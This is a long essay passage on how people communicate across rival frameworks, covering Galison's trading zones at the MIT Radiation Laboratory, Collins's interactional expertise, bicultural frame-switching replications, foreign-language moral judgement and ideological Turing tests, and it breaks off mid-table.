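The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in late 1940 to build radar around a British device that produced microwaves. Its founders began in a single room, 4-133, and laid it out like a radar set, with one area for people working on the receiver and another for those working on the display. An engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared the display corner with a physicist trained at Cambridge. One physicist said that seminars gave too little detail and that nobody read the reports, so people had to work side by side.

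Radio engineers built their circuits from wires, coils and capacitors. These were about as long as the waves that radar used, and in Galison's account they acted as antennas and radiated the energy away. Radar circuits were instead hollow copper pipes with slits and cavities. An engineer who cut a slit in a pipe needed to know how much of the wave would bounce back, but he could not work this out from his training in radio.

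Julian Schwinger, a theoretical physicist in his twenties, worked on this problem with his group. He started from Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism. Solving them close to a slit is very hard, and each new shape is a new problem. Further along the pipe, though, the field settles into two simple waves, one going towards the slit and one coming back. Let Γ be the ratio of the returning wave's electric field to the incoming one's at some chosen point. The standard formula

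z = (1 + Γ) / (1 − Γ)

converts this into an impedance z, the quantity engineers use for how a component resists alternating current, measured here relative to the pipe. If nothing comes back, Γ is 0 and z is 1, which an engineer reads as a perfect match. If the whole wave comes back reversed, Γ is −1 and z is 0, a short circuit. Once the physicists had worked out Γ for a slit, they could give the engineers a small imaginary circuit of coils and capacitors with the same z. Engineers were used to this, since they already did their sums on loudspeakers as if these were plain electrical circuits, and they could combine the imaginary circuits with familiar algebra.

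The engineers accepted that "voltage" in a hollow pipe did not mean quite what it meant between two wires, and the physicists stopped trying to describe the field inside the slit. A physicist would presumably have said that the slit was really a disturbance in a field, while an engineer might have called it a capacitor, but both would have predicted the same reflected wave.

Schwinger also used ideas from radar in his own field. After the war he worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, in which calculations kept giving infinite answers. He treated the high-energy processes that nobody could observe as he had treated the field in the slit, absorbing the unknown details into a few quantities that experimenters can measure. Physicists call this renormalisation. The evidence for the link to radar is Schwinger's own later account, and such recollections can become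 neater over time, as Kuhn's did. But Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on Japanese radar and solved the same problem independently, also said that his war work had mattered.

### Simulating neutrons by chance

Monte Carlo simulation, to which *Image and Logic* devotes a chapter, brought together physicists, mathematicians, statisticians and others who had no common training. Weapons designers at Los Alamos wanted to know how neutrons multiply in a bomb, and they could not solve the equations. They programmed a computer to follow one imaginary neutron at a time. One random number decided how far the neutron went before it hit a nucleus, and another decided whether the nucleus deflected it, swallowed it or split. The average over many neutrons gave an answer, with an error that shrinks as

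1/√N

for N neutrons, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Users of the Monte Carlo method agreed on how to draw random numbers and estimate the error, but not on what the method was. Some thought it was only a trick for solving an equation approximately. The chemist Gilbert King thought it copied nature more directly than the equation did, because nature works by chance. They also argued about whether a simulation was a theory or an experiment. Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007), notes from a talk by Galison, lists simulation among the fields that had to develop a jargon, then a pidgin and then a creole.

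### How this differs from being bilingual

Kuhn's bilingual has to learn a whole second vocabulary and keep it separate from her own, while traders learn a few terms and procedures and can mix them freely. Galison tests this difference on "mass", one of Kuhn's examples. Around 1905 Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham thought an electron's mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field, while Einstein began with clocks and rulers and did not address the electron's structure. Kuhn said the old and new kinds of mass could be measured in the same way only at low speeds. But Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer measured the mass of very fast electrons by bending their paths with electric and magnetic fields, and every theorist involved accepted that the results bore on his theory. When one set of Kaufmann's results conflicted with Lorentz's hypothesis, Lorentz wrote that he would have to give it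 up.

Feyerabend had suggested that scientists in this position might translate so quickly that they do not notice. Galison searched for signs of this and found no paper, published or unpublished, in which Einstein calculated from Lorentz's starting point or Lorentz from Einstein's. This is good evidence that they did not work in each other's theories, but they may still have understood them. Lorentz remarked that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced", which summarizes the difference so well that he probably knew more than a pidgin.

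A pidgin mostly leaves out the reasons for the rules it conveys. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned one textbook on quantum field theory but wrote two. The first, for experimenters, gives rules for calculating, for instance, how a photon bounces off an electron. The second proves results that the first only states, including that two electrons cannot occupy the same state. The symbol ψ describes a single particle in the first book, but in the second it is an operator that can create and destroy particles at each point. An experimenter can use the rules for years without knowing this. If a rule gives a strange answer, he may have to ask a theorist whether the mistake is in his arithmetic or in the theory.

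This is a serious limitation for people who want to understand a rival, because a pidgin cannot teach them why the other side believes what it does, just as selling eggs did not teach the shopkeeper about baptised money. But such a language need not be a poor copy of the original. Galison notes that Bjorken and Drell thought their rules might outlast the theory behind them.

### Power, and how far the metaphor stretches

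Critics have objected that "trade" suggests a bargain between equals. Police Motu, for example, was partly a language for arresting people. Galison answered that the weaker group can also influence the stronger. Radio engineers had much less prestige than theoretical physicists, yet they changed how Schwinger did theory. Linguists have suggested that a weaker group often supplies a pidgin's grammar and a stronger group its words, and Galison suspected that the engineers had similarly supplied methods of calculation and the physicists most of the terms. His answer is reasonable for radar, where the physicists needed the engineers and everyone wanted the same result, but less convincing for a colony. Galison allowed that when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, the weaker side may have almost no influence on it. He doubted that such a complete imbalance has ever existed, because enslaved people's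 cultures changed even those of their owners.

A second complaint is that every field is a mixture of something, so the term applies everywhere and explains nothing. Galison replied that it applies only where each group has a fairly stable set of practices that go together. He would not use it for the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who was neither a theorist nor an experimenter in the modern sense. But he used "language" very broadly, to include circuit diagrams and computer code, and he spoke of pidgins without words. Others have since applied the idea to management, as in *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones*, which takes the Radiation Laboratory as its model. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, complain that people use the term to settle worries about communication between cultures "without looking deeply into the detail of how such things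 work".

It is also unclear how much of the cooperation on radar depended on a pidgin. Schwinger seems to have learned a good deal of engineering, which suggests that one person fluent in both fields may sometimes make cooperation possible without the shared language Galison describes.

### Talking physics without doing any

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, built a theory around such people, who master the language of a specialism without being able to practise it. He calls this interactional expertise. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think a community needs both talk and practice to develop its concepts, but an individual member can learn them from talk alone. Their early example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost completely disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world she could hardly act in. They admit that Sacks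 was not writing to test their theory and that the case is not reliable evidence.

Collins (2016) describes his own case in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, and from the mid-1990s he spent much of his time among them. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect the waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish said that LIGO's forty-metre prototype was already quiet enough and that only the extra length was still needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a way of building up the light inside the instrument that the large machine would need. Barish said it had not and agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, but he thought this would be a matter of dull engineering, not fundamental physics.

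Collins's objection drew partly on the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. Still, he knew which question to ask next, which someone who had only memorised the objection probably would not have known. He did not claim that this entitled him to help design the machine.

Collins then took a test in which he and a gravitational physicist each wrote answers to seven questions about gravitational waves, set by a specialist. Rivelles (2006), a physicist's blog, prints some of the questions, including whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive in all directions. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

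The two who chose him prove little, since two people guessing at random would both do so a quarter of the time. The more interesting fact is that none of the nine identified the real physicist. If each had a probability p of doing so, the chance that all nine would fail is

(1 − p)⁹

which falls below 5% only when p is more than about 0.28. So the result rules out judges who usually spot the outsider, but it is compatible with judges who spot him a quarter of the time.

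The rules also helped Collins. He and Evans say they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate, and edited the answers to remove signs of style. *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book in Physics World, reports that an experimenter in the field said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who could pass the test. That seems right for checking a calculation, but Collins may have been the better judge of which disputes the specialists took seriously.

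### Colour-blind players and perfect pitch

To test whether exposure to a group's talk or individual talent made the difference, Collins and his colleagues ran similar games with other groups. In one game, a judge who sees colours normally sends questions to two hidden players. One also sees colours normally and answers honestly, while the other is colour-blind and pretends not to be. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about red and green, so on Collins's theory they should do well. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that the judges could not tell the two players apart.

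The comparison case was perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. People without it rarely spend much time among those who have it, so they should be poor at pretending to have it, and they were. *Experiments with interactional expertise* concludes that judges could pick out people who were poorly immersed in a group's language but could not tell the well immersed from full members.

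This comparison is better evidence than the physics test, because both games ask people to talk about an experience they lack and differ mainly in how much immersion those people have had. But the two abilities are not equally easy to fake, since most people know that grass is green and there may be no equally common knowledge about what it is like to hear a B flat. Collins and Evans later tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find a point at which talk was no longer enough, and were surprised when they did not. They now think that some conditions present from birth may affect the brain early enough to set a limit.

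They also extended the game to social groups. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* mentions atheists pretending to be Christians, which is close to an ideological Turing test.

Galison accepts that Collins can hold such conversations but thinks he has learned a pidgin, the stripped-down talk that physicists use away from their calculations. Collins and Evans think he has learned the physicists' real language. The test banned mathematics, so it covered only what physicists can say without it, which supports Galison's view. The argument with Barish favours Collins a little, because Barish did not have to simplify much for him.

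### Four kinds of trading zone

Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman, who studies science and technology, worked out where each idea applies. Their 2007 typology classifies cooperation by whether it is free or coerced, and by whether the groups end up with one culture or keep several.

| | Cultures stay separate | Cultures become one |
|---|---|---|
| Free cooperation | "Fractionated": groups share an object, or a few people learn the other side's language | "Interlanguage": groups develop a new language, as in biochemistry |
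| Coercion | "Enforced": one side obeys without sharing any ideas, like galley slaves | "Subversive": the stronger side's language replaces the other |

Galison's pidgins and creoles belong in one of the four boxes, and Collins's interactional expertise in another. Groups can move between boxes. The radar teams began as separate professions, but within a few years students were learning microwave electronics as its own subject. MacIntyre's Irish speakers were moving toward the bottom-right box, since English later replaced Irish in most of the country.

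The typology deals with the complaint about power better than Galison's reply does, because it includes coercion in the description. But it is harder to apply than it looks, since the physicists and engineers at MIT had volunteered but were working in wartime, so their cooperation may not have been free.

### What cooperation without conversion needs

The mathematicians and string theorists who clashed around 1990 shared almost nothing except a number that both could calculate. The mathematicians were counting curves of different degrees on a certain geometrical shape, and had found 2,875 of the first degree and 609,250 of the second. For the third degree, two Norwegians using a computer program got 2,682,549,425, while physicists using methods that the mathematicians could not follow got 317,206,375. The Norwegians then found a mistake in their program and got the physicists' answer. The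 two groups started to learn each other's methods in earnest only after this, and joint papers and conferences followed.

Both sides cared about the number and agreed that there was only one right answer. The Azande families who took revenge for each other's dead had no common result to compare. When groups disagree about values, there may be no number to check, but they can sometimes agree on what to do. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's study of disputes over the Everglades, where environmentalists, farmers, tribal groups and regulators negotiated a limited set of recommendations about water. They kept their incompatible aims and did not have to agree on what the wetlands were for. Similarly, two groups of AI forecasters with opposed expectations later wrote a joint statement.

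Physicists and engineers need somebody who understands both sides when their shared procedure breaks down. A rule such as Schwinger's equivalent circuit works for the slits it was made for, but an engineer who meets a new shape has to consult someone who knows how the rule was derived. The groups also need a continuing reason to deal with each other. Soldiers and civilians in the Korean War made up pidgins of English and Korean, and some of these disappeared when the fighting stopped.

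## People raised in two cultures: switching between ways of interpreting events

Julian Schwinger learned engineering as an adult, after training as a physicist, but many people acquire two ways of interpreting events in childhood, one at home and the other at school or from television. Hong Kong was a British colony until 1997, and its students in the 1990s typically came from Chinese families, took lessons in English and knew Mickey Mouse as well as the Monkey King. Psychologists call people who have absorbed two cultures bicultural. Frame switching occurs when cues from one of those cultures change how a bicultural person interprets events. The best-known experiments on frame switching used a picture of fish.

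### Icons and a fish

In 1994 the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng showed students in China and the United States cartoons of a blue fish that joined a group of other fish or swam away from it. The Americans tended to explain its movements by something inside the fish, and the Chinese by something outside it, such as the group. The two nationalities did not differ when the moving shapes were a circle and a rectangle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* that a replication in 2024 found a similar difference. But China and the United States also differ in wealth, politics and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the influence of culture.

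Ying-yi Hong and her colleagues got round this problem by using students who had both cultures. They showed Hong Kong students eight pictures of Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall and a dragon, or eight American ones, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, or neutral scenes such as clouds. The students then looked at one fish swimming in front of a group. They rated on a 12-point scale whether the others were chasing it or it was leading them, and in a separate experiment they explained its behaviour in their own words. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, give the original results:

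| Pictures | Mean confidence that the fish is leading | Explanations by something inside the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6.28 | 52% |
| Neutral | 6.74 | 72% |
| American | 7.22 | 84% |

Hong published these experiments in 1997, and they became the core of *Multicultural Minds* (2000), which she wrote with Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Verónica Benet-Martínez. The paper also describes a version about people, in which an overweight boy at a buffet with his friends eats a cake against his doctor's advice. Students who had seen Chinese icons gave more weight to the boy's social situation.

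The difference in confidence between the Chinese and American groups was 0.38 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small to moderate. The samples were also small. Wang and colleagues count 75 students in the 1997 study, and the percentages in the table exactly match 13, 18 and 21 students out of 25. With groups that small, if one student in the Chinese group and one in the American group had answered differently, the gap would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers also assigned whole classes to the pictures, so some of the gap could come from differences between the classes.

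### How a dragon might change an explanation

Hong and her co-authors explained the results with a theory of memory in which a bicultural person stores two networks of ideas, and seeing a dragon activates the Chinese one. Ideas in that network, perhaps about what people owe their families, then come to mind more easily for a short time. The person interprets anything ambiguous she meets next using whichever ideas are most accessible. The two networks can contradict each other because only one guides her thinking at any moment. Feyerabend's bilingual scientist deliberately keeps two sets of concepts apart in much the same way.

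The theory makes testable predictions. Someone who never absorbed the second culture should not respond to its icons, because they have no network to activate. The activated ideas also have to fit what the person is looking at to affect their interpretation. In a 2003 experiment, Hong and her colleagues found that the icons made a difference only when the leading fish had a different colour from the others, which made the contrast between an individual and a group obvious. People who notice what the icons are supposed to do may also react against them.

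### Going against the cue

Benet-Martínez, Janxin Leu, Fiona Lee and Morris proposed in *Negotiating biculturalism* (2002) that biculturals' response to a cue depends on bicultural identity integration, the degree to which they see their two cultures as compatible rather than opposed. Across three studies, Chinese Americans who saw their cultures as compatible followed the cue, explaining events more by outside causes after Chinese icons and more by inner causes after American icons. Those who felt their cultures were opposed reacted against the cue and showed the reverse pattern.

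One explanation is that a person who feels torn between two cultures takes a reminder of one as pressure and defends the other. Another is that she has stored the cultures as opposites, so that each brings the other to mind. Later experiments varied whether the icons were pleasant. The pattern reversed with unpleasant icons, and people who felt no conflict went against the cue. Integration may not be a very stable trait. In four experiments, *Managing two cultural identities* found that people reported more of it when a task or posture had encouraged them to focus on the whole of something rather than its details.

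Identity integration matters for replications because two opposite responses can cancel out. Suppose that a share q of the participants follow the cue, with an effect of size d, and the rest go against it equally strongly. The average effect is then

qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

which is zero when half of them go each way. A study that finds no average effect could therefore be hiding two real ones. But researchers can use this to excuse any result unless they measure integration beforehand and predict who will go which way.

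### Trying the fish again

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran six preregistered experiments in Hong Kong with 2,671 people in total, committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Hong supplied materials. In the first experiment, which used the original icons, average confidence that the fish was leading was 8.66 after Chinese pictures, 8.73 after clouds and 8.83 after American pictures. When students explained the fish in their own words, the group shown Chinese pictures gave the most internal explanations, at 92%.

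To give the effect a better chance of appearing, the later experiments used newer icons, people over thirty who had grown up under British rule, a leading fish that stood out from the rest, and materials only in English or only in Chinese. In the second experiment, the Chinese pictures made students significantly more confident that the fish was leading, the opposite of the predicted effect. Across all six experiments, the difference was 0.035 of a standard deviation, also in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. That rules out an effect anywhere near the original 0.38, at least for people in Hong Kong today.

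Opposite responses could still have cancelled each other out, so Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales checked whether the effect depended on how strongly people felt their Chinese and Western sides. They found no sign that it did, although the strength of those feelings is not quite the same as conflict between the two sides.

Their preferred explanation is that Hong Kong has changed. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who called themselves Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% to 8.1%, and in all six experiments people favoured internal explanations more than the 1997 students had. They think the original finding is unlikely to be a false positive because studies in the early 2000s repeated it. But the two studies they cite both shared authors with *Multicultural Minds*, and the participants in one of them, *Negotiating biculturalism*, were Chinese Americans. A false positive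 seems more likely than they suggest.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite result in the same year. Among 107 Hong Kong students, those who had seen American icons favoured internal explanations more than those who had seen Chinese ones, by 1.48 standard deviations, about four times the original effect. Among 272 students in mainland China, the difference was 1.06 standard deviations. The study was not preregistered. Averaging ten questions about the fish, where the original used a single scale, probably reduced the noise and made the effect look larger. Wang and colleagues also asked the students who saw cultural icons which country each picture stood for, so some may have guessed the study's purpose.

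Their best idea was to include people who should not switch. They tested 258 mainland adults born before 1978, when China began to open to foreign trade, and found no significant effect. They took this to mean that these adults were not bicultural, but conceded that older people may respond less to such pictures. However, their estimate for this group was 0.27, with a range from −0.12 to 0.66, which is compatible with the effect Hong reported in 1997. It is also unclear in what sense the students were bicultural, because fewer than one in ten had studied abroad. If liking McDonald's and *Transformers* films is enough to make someone bicultural, the word means much less than it did in colonial Hong Kong.

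Earlier reviews were more encouraging. Oyserman and Lee (2008) pooled experiments that prompted people to think about themselves as individuals or as members of a group, and found moderate effects on thinking and small ones on values and self-descriptions. Wu (2021) later repeated a classic experiment of this kind with a preregistered design and found no shift in self-descriptions, value endorsement or judgments of social obligation.

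There is a wider dispute about priming, the general name for influencing people with cues of this sort. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a moderate effect on behaviour across many studies, even after adjusting for studies that researchers never published. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critic's blog post, answers that a meta-analysis inherits the faults of the studies in it. The arithmetic of small samples shows how this can happen. With n people in each of two groups, a difference reaches significance only if it is larger than about

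2 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. For 25 people a group this is 0.57. If journals publish only the significant results, every published study of that size will report an effect of at least 0.57, even if the true effect is 0.1. Statistical corrections can remove some of this bias, but they rely on assumptions about which studies are missing.

The Hong Kong experiments by Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales deserve more weight than Wang's study or the older literature, because they were much larger and their analysis was fixed in advance. Showing people a few cultural icons has at most a weak effect on how they explain events. The difference Morris and Peng found between Chinese and American students is better supported, so the habits of interpretation may be real even if icons can't switch people between them.

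### Answering in another language

Language is a cue that bilingual people encounter all day. In the early 1960s the linguist Susan Ervin-Tripp asked Japanese women living in San Francisco to finish the same sentences in Japanese and in English, at separate sessions. When one woman completed a sentence about her wishes conflicting with her family's, she wrote of great unhappiness in the Japanese version and said in the English version that she did what she wanted. Michael Ross and his colleagues later asked Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves. Those who wrote in Chinese mentioned the groups they belonged to more often than those who wrote in English.

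A dissertation, *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, combined published and unpublished studies up to 2022, covering 6,693 people. On average, people's answers moved towards the norms of the language they were using by 0.27 of a standard deviation. If two people answer the same question, one in Chinese and one in English, the one using Chinese will give the more typically Chinese answer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is small and varied with the East Asian language, but it is more credible than the older results on icons because the dissertation included unpublished work.

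It is less clear that a second way of thinking produces the shift. A translated question may not mean quite the same as the original. People also adjust what they say to their listeners, and they may assume that a questionnaire in Chinese will have a Chinese reader. *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals* describes Greek-English bilinguals who said they felt concern for a character when they heard his story in Greek and indifference when they heard it in English. Their feelings may have differed, or they may have said what they thought a Greek listener would expect.

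The foreign-language effect is a separate finding about people who have learned a language without necessarily absorbing its culture. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would sacrifice one man to save five. Those who used a foreign language were substantially more willing. The researchers thought that a foreign language stirs less emotion and so weakens the intuition against killing.

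Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, compared two versions of the trolley problem. In the footbridge version, stopping a runaway trolley requires pushing a man off a bridge, while in the other it only requires diverting the trolley. Using a foreign language made people more willing to push the man but no more willing to divert the trolley. It dulled their emotions in both cases, so emotion could not explain the difference. They suggested that using a foreign language gives people less access to the social and moral norms they learned in their own.

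A duller explanation is that some people misunderstand the question. Most people refuse to push the man, so if a few readers are lost and answer at random, the number willing to push him will rise. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, examined this with Russian speakers reading English. They used a method that compares dilemmas in which harming someone saves more people with dilemmas in which it does not. Let U be the probability that concern for the outcome decides an answer, and D the probability that, when it does not, dislike of harm does. Then

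P(reject harm that does no good) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm that saves more people) = (1 − U)D

U is the first line minus the second. A reader who answers at random rejects half of the harms of each kind, so U is zero. The method can therefore distinguish someone who cares more about saving lives from someone who has not followed the story. Kirova and colleagues concluded that proficiency and comprehension both matter to the effect.

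Later estimates of the effect are also smaller. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a meta-analysis that found it only in personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm the victim directly, as on the footbridge. Even there, it was smaller than what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. It may be unreliable, or a foreign language may affect several parts of the judgement in ways that partly cancel out. Either way, a person's morals depend on language much less than the title of the 2014 paper suggests.

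### How far the comparison with frameworks goes

Bicultural people are the closest everyday example of people who can think inside two frameworks. They show that someone can have two habits of interpretation without merging them or giving one up. But they were not persuaded to adopt the second habit, as a Hong Kong student does not weigh the Western way of explaining behaviour and then decide to learn it. We can therefore learn little from them about what happens to an adult who studies a view she rejects.

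People who came to their second culture later may be a better guide. Wang and colleagues describe a 2016 study that compared people who had grown up in mixed households or emigrated very young with people who had met a second culture later, for instance as foreign students. Only the later group's explanations changed with the icons, perhaps because the first group had blended the two cultures into one way of thinking. If that is right, learning a framework as an adult may make it easier to keep it separate from one's own. But experiments of this kind have not held up well.

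The habits also rarely produce the contradictions that Kuhn expected when people mix two lexicons. Lavoisier and Priestley could not both be right about whether mercury was an element, but the boy at the buffet may have eaten the cake both because he was greedy and because his friends were eating it. The original 12-point scale forced students to trade one kind of explanation against the other, and Wang and colleagues point out that some people may accept both. A student who says on Monday that the fish is leading and on Tuesday that the others are chasing it has not got any fact wrong, because the fish exist only in a picture.

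Frame switching also differs from fluency. Researchers measure whether people's answers move towards the average answer in another country, but do not ask people from that country whether the answers sound right. The switch is also thought to happen without the person noticing, whereas someone arguing from a rival view must be able to adopt it deliberately and know that she has done so.

Switching may also be uncomfortable. In *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* (2018), 127 bicultural people in the United States and Canada recalled either a time they had switched between cultures or a time they had not. Those who recalled switching remembered feeling less authentic. The finding relies on memory, and it might not apply in cultures that expect people to behave differently in different company.

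A case closer to two rival frameworks comes from South Africa, where the psychologists Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman asked people in Sesotho-speaking communities in 2008 what causes AIDS. Many accepted both infection and witchcraft as causes. Some combined them, for example by saying that a witch had led someone to sleep with an infected partner. The Azande combined witchcraft with natural causes in the same way. These people avoid a contradiction by using the two frameworks to answer different questions, and they have to choose between them only if somebody asks whether witches exist.

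## Ideological Turing tests: passing for someone who holds the view

In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib in 2011, people who hold a view judge whether a candidate who rejects it could pass for one of them. In experiments on frame switching, by contrast, members of the other culture do not judge the answers.

### Caplan's bet

Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and columnist who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain coherently what conservatives think because they listen to them. Krugman said that a conservative asked what liberals want will come up with something bizarre, such as that they want everybody to ride trains because it makes people more collectivist. Caplan thought this was self-congratulation but liked the idea behind it because people can test it.

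In Alan Turing's original game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) counts the judges' freedom to ask anything and press on any weakness they notice as a strength of the game. Caplan's proposed test kept this feature. He would sit in a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had PhDs in social science, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Pure guessing would give each of the six about a sixth of the votes, so an impostor who got no more than that would have done as well as anyone could.

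Caplan offered to bet money that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and that any libertarian with a doctorate from a top-ten department could too. He argued that nobody could get a PhD in economics at Princeton in the 1990s without learning the case for government intervention, but that it was easy to get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives.

One of Caplan's readers, an American Jew, was sure that he could pass for a Christian far more easily than his Christian friends could pass for Jews, because minorities are surrounded by the majority's views. Another, a former socialist, said that he could still state the socialist arguments but might have trouble making them convincing. If exposure matters this much, Caplan could have won his bet without being any more open-minded than Krugman.

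Krugman does not seem to have taken up the bet. Two days later Caplan posted his own imitation of a conservative, together with a piece in which the liberal economist Brad DeLong set out the argument of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick in 14 steps. In the comments at Econlib (2011), one reader said Caplan had fooled him, and another thought his conservative sounded like a moderate who leaned left. A third objected that Nozick never made the claims in more than half of DeLong's steps. Someone also pointed out that both authors had signed their pieces, so neither piece was a Turing test. The blogger Leah Libresco later ran anonymous tests between atheists and Christians.

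### Restating a view and improving it

A critic can also ask the holders of a view to judge his account of it without hiding who he is. One of Caplan's readers described debates organised by the writer Stewart Brand, in which each debater had to interview the other and then restate his position to his satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended much the same to critics in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), as a cure for the tendency to caricature opponents. *Tools for Thinking* (2014), a blog post, lists his four rules, which he attributed to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

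1. Describe the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they would be glad to have put it like that themselves.
2. Say where you agree with them, above all on opinions that few people share.
3. Say what they have taught you.
4. Only then say a word of criticism.

Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading* that scientists and philosophers almost never follow the first rule. He thought it may often not be worth following, though it would save a lot of time for readers like him who want a quick sense of a debate.

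People often call this steelmanning, but a steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument, whether or not anybody on the other side uses it. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that Dennett's first rule asks only for a clear and fair restatement. The strongest argument for refusing a Covid vaccine may be that it did little for healthy young people, but many people who refused may have distrusted the government or hated needles. In an ideological Turing test, a candidate who talked only about age-adjusted risks would sound more like an epidemiologist than like one of them.

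A good argument can even make a real believer seem insincere. The economist David Friedman told Caplan's readers about a conversation at Harvard in 1964, when he was supporting Barry Goldwater, the conservative candidate for president. A friendly stranger had never heard any of his arguments and had no answers to them. The stranger finally asked, tentatively, whether Friedman was defending Goldwater as a joke.

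Improving an opponent's argument can also be unfair to somebody else. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call this the iron man fallacy. In one of their examples, Eric Cantor, a senior Republican in Congress, denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, had correctly said that Reagan did. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that income tax rates were much lower after Reagan's years in office than before. That was a much better claim, but Cantor had not made it, and the blogger used it to accuse Stahl of dishonesty.

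Aikin and Casey also advise against improving an argument if it is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, if the work would take time needed for better arguments, or if the attention will encourage its author to produce more like it. They approve of a teacher who turns a student's vague complaint about John Rawls into a serious objection, as long as the student learns something from it.

Dennett and Rapoport both thought that a fair restatement makes a critic more persuasive. Younis ran three experiments with 200 people each, in which participants read short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, distorted it or ignored it, and then always gave the same argument for the other charity. On seven-point scales, people rated speakers who distorted the case about 0.4 points less trustworthy and about 0.7 points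 less reasonable than those who restated it accurately. But people trusted speakers who restated the case accurately no more than those who ignored it, and the three kinds of speaker were about equally persuasive. The experiments don't quite test Dennett's claim, because he was thinking of the person being criticized and Younis's participants were bystanders.

### Pretending to belong to the other party

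In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan by telephone while a white colleague posed as him in person. The local chapter eventually wanted him to lead it. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni tells this story in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a post on his blog Experimental History about a study he ran with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols.

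Researchers recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online in 2019 and asked each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because". They assigned the party at random, so about half of the writers had to lie, and promised a bonus to anyone who convinced a majority of readers. They then showed 16 statements to each of 746 other partisans, who knew how the statements were produced and earned up to $4 for telling the real ones from the fakes.

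The readers did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. To measure this the researchers used a standard quantity called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Readers' ability to tell real statements from fakes is measured by d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real statements that they call real, F is the share of fakes that they call real, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If a reader accepts 60% of the real statements and 60% of the fakes, her d′ is zero, which is no better than chance. The actual readers scored close to zero, and they accepted too many statements of both kinds. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

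Strong partisans were as good as moderates at both writing and detecting imitations. Having friends and family in the other party made little difference. Writers could not predict whether their own statement would succeed.

To check whether the fakes were perfect, Nichols trained several statistical models to sort real statements from fake ones. Most did no better than people, but one, a type of regression that picks out the most useful words, was right about 70% of the time. He later improved on that by adding a language model called BERT. The fakes therefore differed from the real statements in some way that readers missed.

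Mastroianni does not say what the difference was. A reader who tried the test online recognised one genuine statement because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote. If the model was picking up details like this, it was detecting invention rather than misunderstanding, since a Democrat can know exactly why people vote Republican without having a Republican childhood to describe.

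### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked judges whether they agreed with an argument rather than whether its author was sincere. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of disputes over veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them.

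The researchers set two pass marks in advance. An imitation met the absolute mark if someone who held the view rated it 6 ("agree") or 7. It met the relative mark if its rating was at least the average that genuine holders' reasons received from their own side, rounded to a whole number.

| Writers | Pretending to be | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed, relative mark | Passed, absolute mark |
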